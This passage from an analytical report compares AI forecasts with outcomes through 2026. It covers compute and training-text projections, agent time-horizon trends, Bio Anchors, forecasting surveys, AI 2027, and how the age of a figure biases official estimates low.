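A narrower claim fits better, because all four fast misses concern inputs and all three slow ones concern capabilities. If each miss had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, a division this clean would happen by chance one time in 64 (2 × 1/2^7). But the misses are not independent. The two forecasts of models above 10^26 FLOP were too high for the same reason, which probably also held back the largest run, and AISI's two rates are fits to one series of tests. Counting each of these groups once leaves four misses and a chance of one in eight. The slow verdicts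 from METR and AISI also come from models made by the same few companies with similar training methods. Merging those as well leaves three misses and a chance of one in four. Even one in four makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because somebody would think of dividing the misses into inputs and capabilities only after seeing the results.

The split also nearly matches the split between suppliers, with Epoch AI covering inputs and METR covering agents, so a quirk in either group's methods could be mistaken for a fact about AI. AISI's results are some evidence against this, because AISI built its own tests and its trend also ran slow.

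Errors in projected compute also carry over to the projected date when training text runs out. If the largest run of 2026 is two to five times smaller than Bengio's group projected, it will need about 1.4 to 2.2 times less text, because the text needed grows with the square root of compute. With demand doubling every year, that alone would delay the date by six to 14 months. The forecast of 2028 rests partly on a compute projection similar to the one that missed, so it may also be too early.

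Agents improved faster than their trend during the same months when the largest known training run hardly grew. If larger runs were the main thing that improved agents, the compute shortfall should have slowed their progress. So the compute error did not carry over to the capability projections, and something else must have more than made up for the shortfall.

### If the largest runs of 2026 are hidden

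An undisclosed training run could change the conclusion about compute, which would then depend on which of the two baselines is used. The table is based on 100 days of training at 40% of the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format. With 8-bit numbers, a developer would need about half as many chips.

| Largest run of 2026 (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Verdict if the baseline is GPT-4 | Verdict if the baseline is Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
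|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^27 | 400,000 | Close | Ran fast |
| 3.4 × 10^27 | 1 million | Ran slow | Close |
| 7.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 million | Ran slow | Ran slow |

At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's computing power would have doubled between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, to the equivalent of roughly 3.5 million H100s. That would have been enough for any of these runs. A run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would have taken about a tenth of that capacity and could easily have gone unnoticed. The largest run in the table, 15 times the size of Grok 4, would have taken around 60% of it, or 30% in the 8-bit format. A run that large is much less likely, because OpenAI used less than a quarter of its compute for final training runs in 2025.

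The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also covers the period before that. The project, a forecasting group, guessed in early 2026 that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, but stressed that its uncertainty was extremely wide. This guess is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Grok-3 was about seven times the size of GPT-4.5, unless GPT-4.5 was much larger than Epoch AI estimated. Both groups agree that the largest training runs grew little in the months after February 2025.

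Hidden runs would not change the agent and hacking results, because METR and AISI tested the finished models. The 2022 text forecast would also still be wrong, because larger runs in 2026 could not make its 2024 date correct. But the contrast between inputs and capabilities would disappear. Compute would have been on trend or ahead of it, and the text forecast would be the only input projection that clearly ran fast. Larger hidden runs would also explain some of the agents' progress, so better methods would explain less of it.

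### How forecasters outside government did

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform society. She guessed the compute required from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her median date, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms, was 2050. Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model in 2023.

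According to Astral Codex Ten's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute but underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold they had assumed, which accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the threefold gap. Faster growth in physical compute, including longer training runs that neither had modelled, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. Over five years, this gap compounds to more than 200-fold.

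Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate because she expected progress on general AI to be slower than on a narrow test. Later research cited by Astral Codex Ten found that progress was faster on hard tasks, which still had a lot of room for improvement, than on the image task, where researchers had already made the easy gains. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

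In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, and 89 experts. They forecast some of the inputs that Cotra had estimated, and Hadshar, working with the institute, compared the two sets in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The estimate for compute per dollar already lay outside the forecasters' 90% interval. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but OpenAI had reportedly spent about $50 million on GPT-4 in 2022, before the tournament ended. The forecasters could not have known this because training costs were secret.

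Forecasts for a single year did better. About 420 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its followers on X, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI and two partner groups analysed the results. The starting values below include the o3 results OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
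| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

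The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest benchmark error was an underestimate on hacking, where AISI's trend was also too slow. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The forecasters also greatly underestimated revenue, even though half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

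The forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Three events are too few to say much about skill, but the forecasters were clearly less accurate about risk than about benchmark scores.

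*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It described AI progress accelerating rapidly as AI systems did more of the work of AI research. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The average across individual predictions was higher, at 75%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

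Whether the project's time-horizon projections ran fast or slow depends on which of its curves one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project first displayed, which contained an error. The central curve gives an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, for the end of 2026. METR's highest published figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, for a model it tested in March. Reaching 120 hours by December would have required a doubling about every seven weeks, much faster than any rate METR has fitted, so the projection for the end of 2026 was probably too fast.

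The outsiders also erred in both directions. Cotra and the tournament forecasters, who drew on older rates, underestimated the pace of progress, while *AI 2027* overestimated it by projecting that AI would speed up its own development. One-year forecasts were generally the closest because a wrong growth rate had less time to compound.

### Changes in method, fitting windows and lost conditions

Better training methods can explain why some projections were too high and others too low. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. If developers can get a better model from the same compute, the largest training run grows more slowly than its trend while capabilities grow faster than theirs. Transformer reports that each GPT generation before GPT-5 was roughly a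 hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Transformer estimates that OpenAI reached that level only with GPT-6 Astra, 13 months after GPT-5.

The 2022 text forecast failed in the same way, because its dates did not account for better filtering and repeated training on the same text. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. In each case the forecaster measured the resources reasonably well but underestimated how much more developers would learn to do with them.

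An explanation that covers errors in both directions could fit almost any result, but the dates offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The October date fits that release well, but the index sped up five months before it, so either the April date is imprecise or something else had already changed.

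The choice of fitting window determined how soon a trend line reflected that change. METR's seven-month doubling time is an average over the years since 2019, most of which came before reasoning models. Using its fit to 2024 models alone would have cut the error in February 2026 from 3.8-fold to 2.2-fold, or by about two-fifths on a logarithmic scale. Eliminating the remaining error would have required information that nobody had in early 2025.

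Trends fitted over long windows are also slow to reflect a stall. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth at fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that rate leads to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, five times the newspaper's figure for Astra. Epoch AI's trend describes the five largest models at any time, so it can continue while the record stays flat and other models catch up, but a reader who used it to project the record would have got a figure far too high.

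Fitting a short window instead is also risky, because the 2024 fit used only seven models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better procedure, fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures. Officials who cite a trend could ask for that comparison before choosing a rate.

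Omitting the conditions attached to the trends did more to obscure what kind of errors occurred than to cause them. Bengio's group, Epoch AI's researchers and AISI all gave conditions or warnings with their trends, but the date in the 2022 text projection, for example, spread more widely than the post that described its assumptions as unrealistic.

The seven-month rate is a slightly different case because no official text extended it to a later date. "Ran slow" therefore describes the projection a reader would naturally have made from the rate. Checking that projection is a fair test of how useful the rate was, but a less fair test of the experts.

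### How old is the number?

A figure is already out of date when it is published, and it gets older until somebody acts on it. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *a* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*). If the quantity doubles every four months, which is close to AISI's estimate for METR's 80% horizon, a 12-month-old figure is three doublings behind, or too low by a factor of eight.

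| Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old | 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (agents, recent rate) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 5.2 months (training compute) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 7 months (agents, long-run rate) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 20 months (chip performance per dollar) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The delay arises because testers need time to measure a model, experts need time to write and review, and readers may consult an annual report until the next edition comes out. Even a figure that was two months old on publication would be 14 months old by then, and with a doubling time of four months it would be too low by a factor of about 11.

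The half-hour statement about agents was off by a factor of six three months after publication. With a doubling time of four months, a gap that large takes about ten months to develop, so most of it had probably developed before publication.

Bengio and colleagues published the first Key Update in October 2025 because, they said, the field moved too fast for one report a year. They cited a rise in the best 50% time horizon from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The August figure was about two months old when the update came out. If the time horizon was doubling every four months, the figure was too low by a factor of about 1.4, which is small enough to count as close.

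Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey underestimated the companies' combined revenue, forecasting $16 billion when the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting revenue they were given, $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that respondents who expected threefold growth would have forecast $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, which would have closed less than a quarter of the gap. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, which almost nobody had expected.

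Age is the only one of these causes whose direction is known in advance. An old figure for a growing quantity is always too low, so official descriptions of what agents can do will tend to understate their abilities even when every measurement was right. Gaps in the record of outcomes have the opposite effect and make projections look too fast. These gaps are widest for training compute, about which developers disclose very little, whereas METR and AISI can test a model once they have access to it. Projections may therefore seem to run fast for inputs and slow for capabilities partly because of which outcomes outsiders can see.

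Readers can update an old figure if they know when it was measured and its growth rate, but the update will be wrong if the growth rate is. Updating a year-old time horizon with the seven-month doubling time multiplies it by 3.3. If the true doubling time was four months, the result would still be too low by a factor of 2.4.
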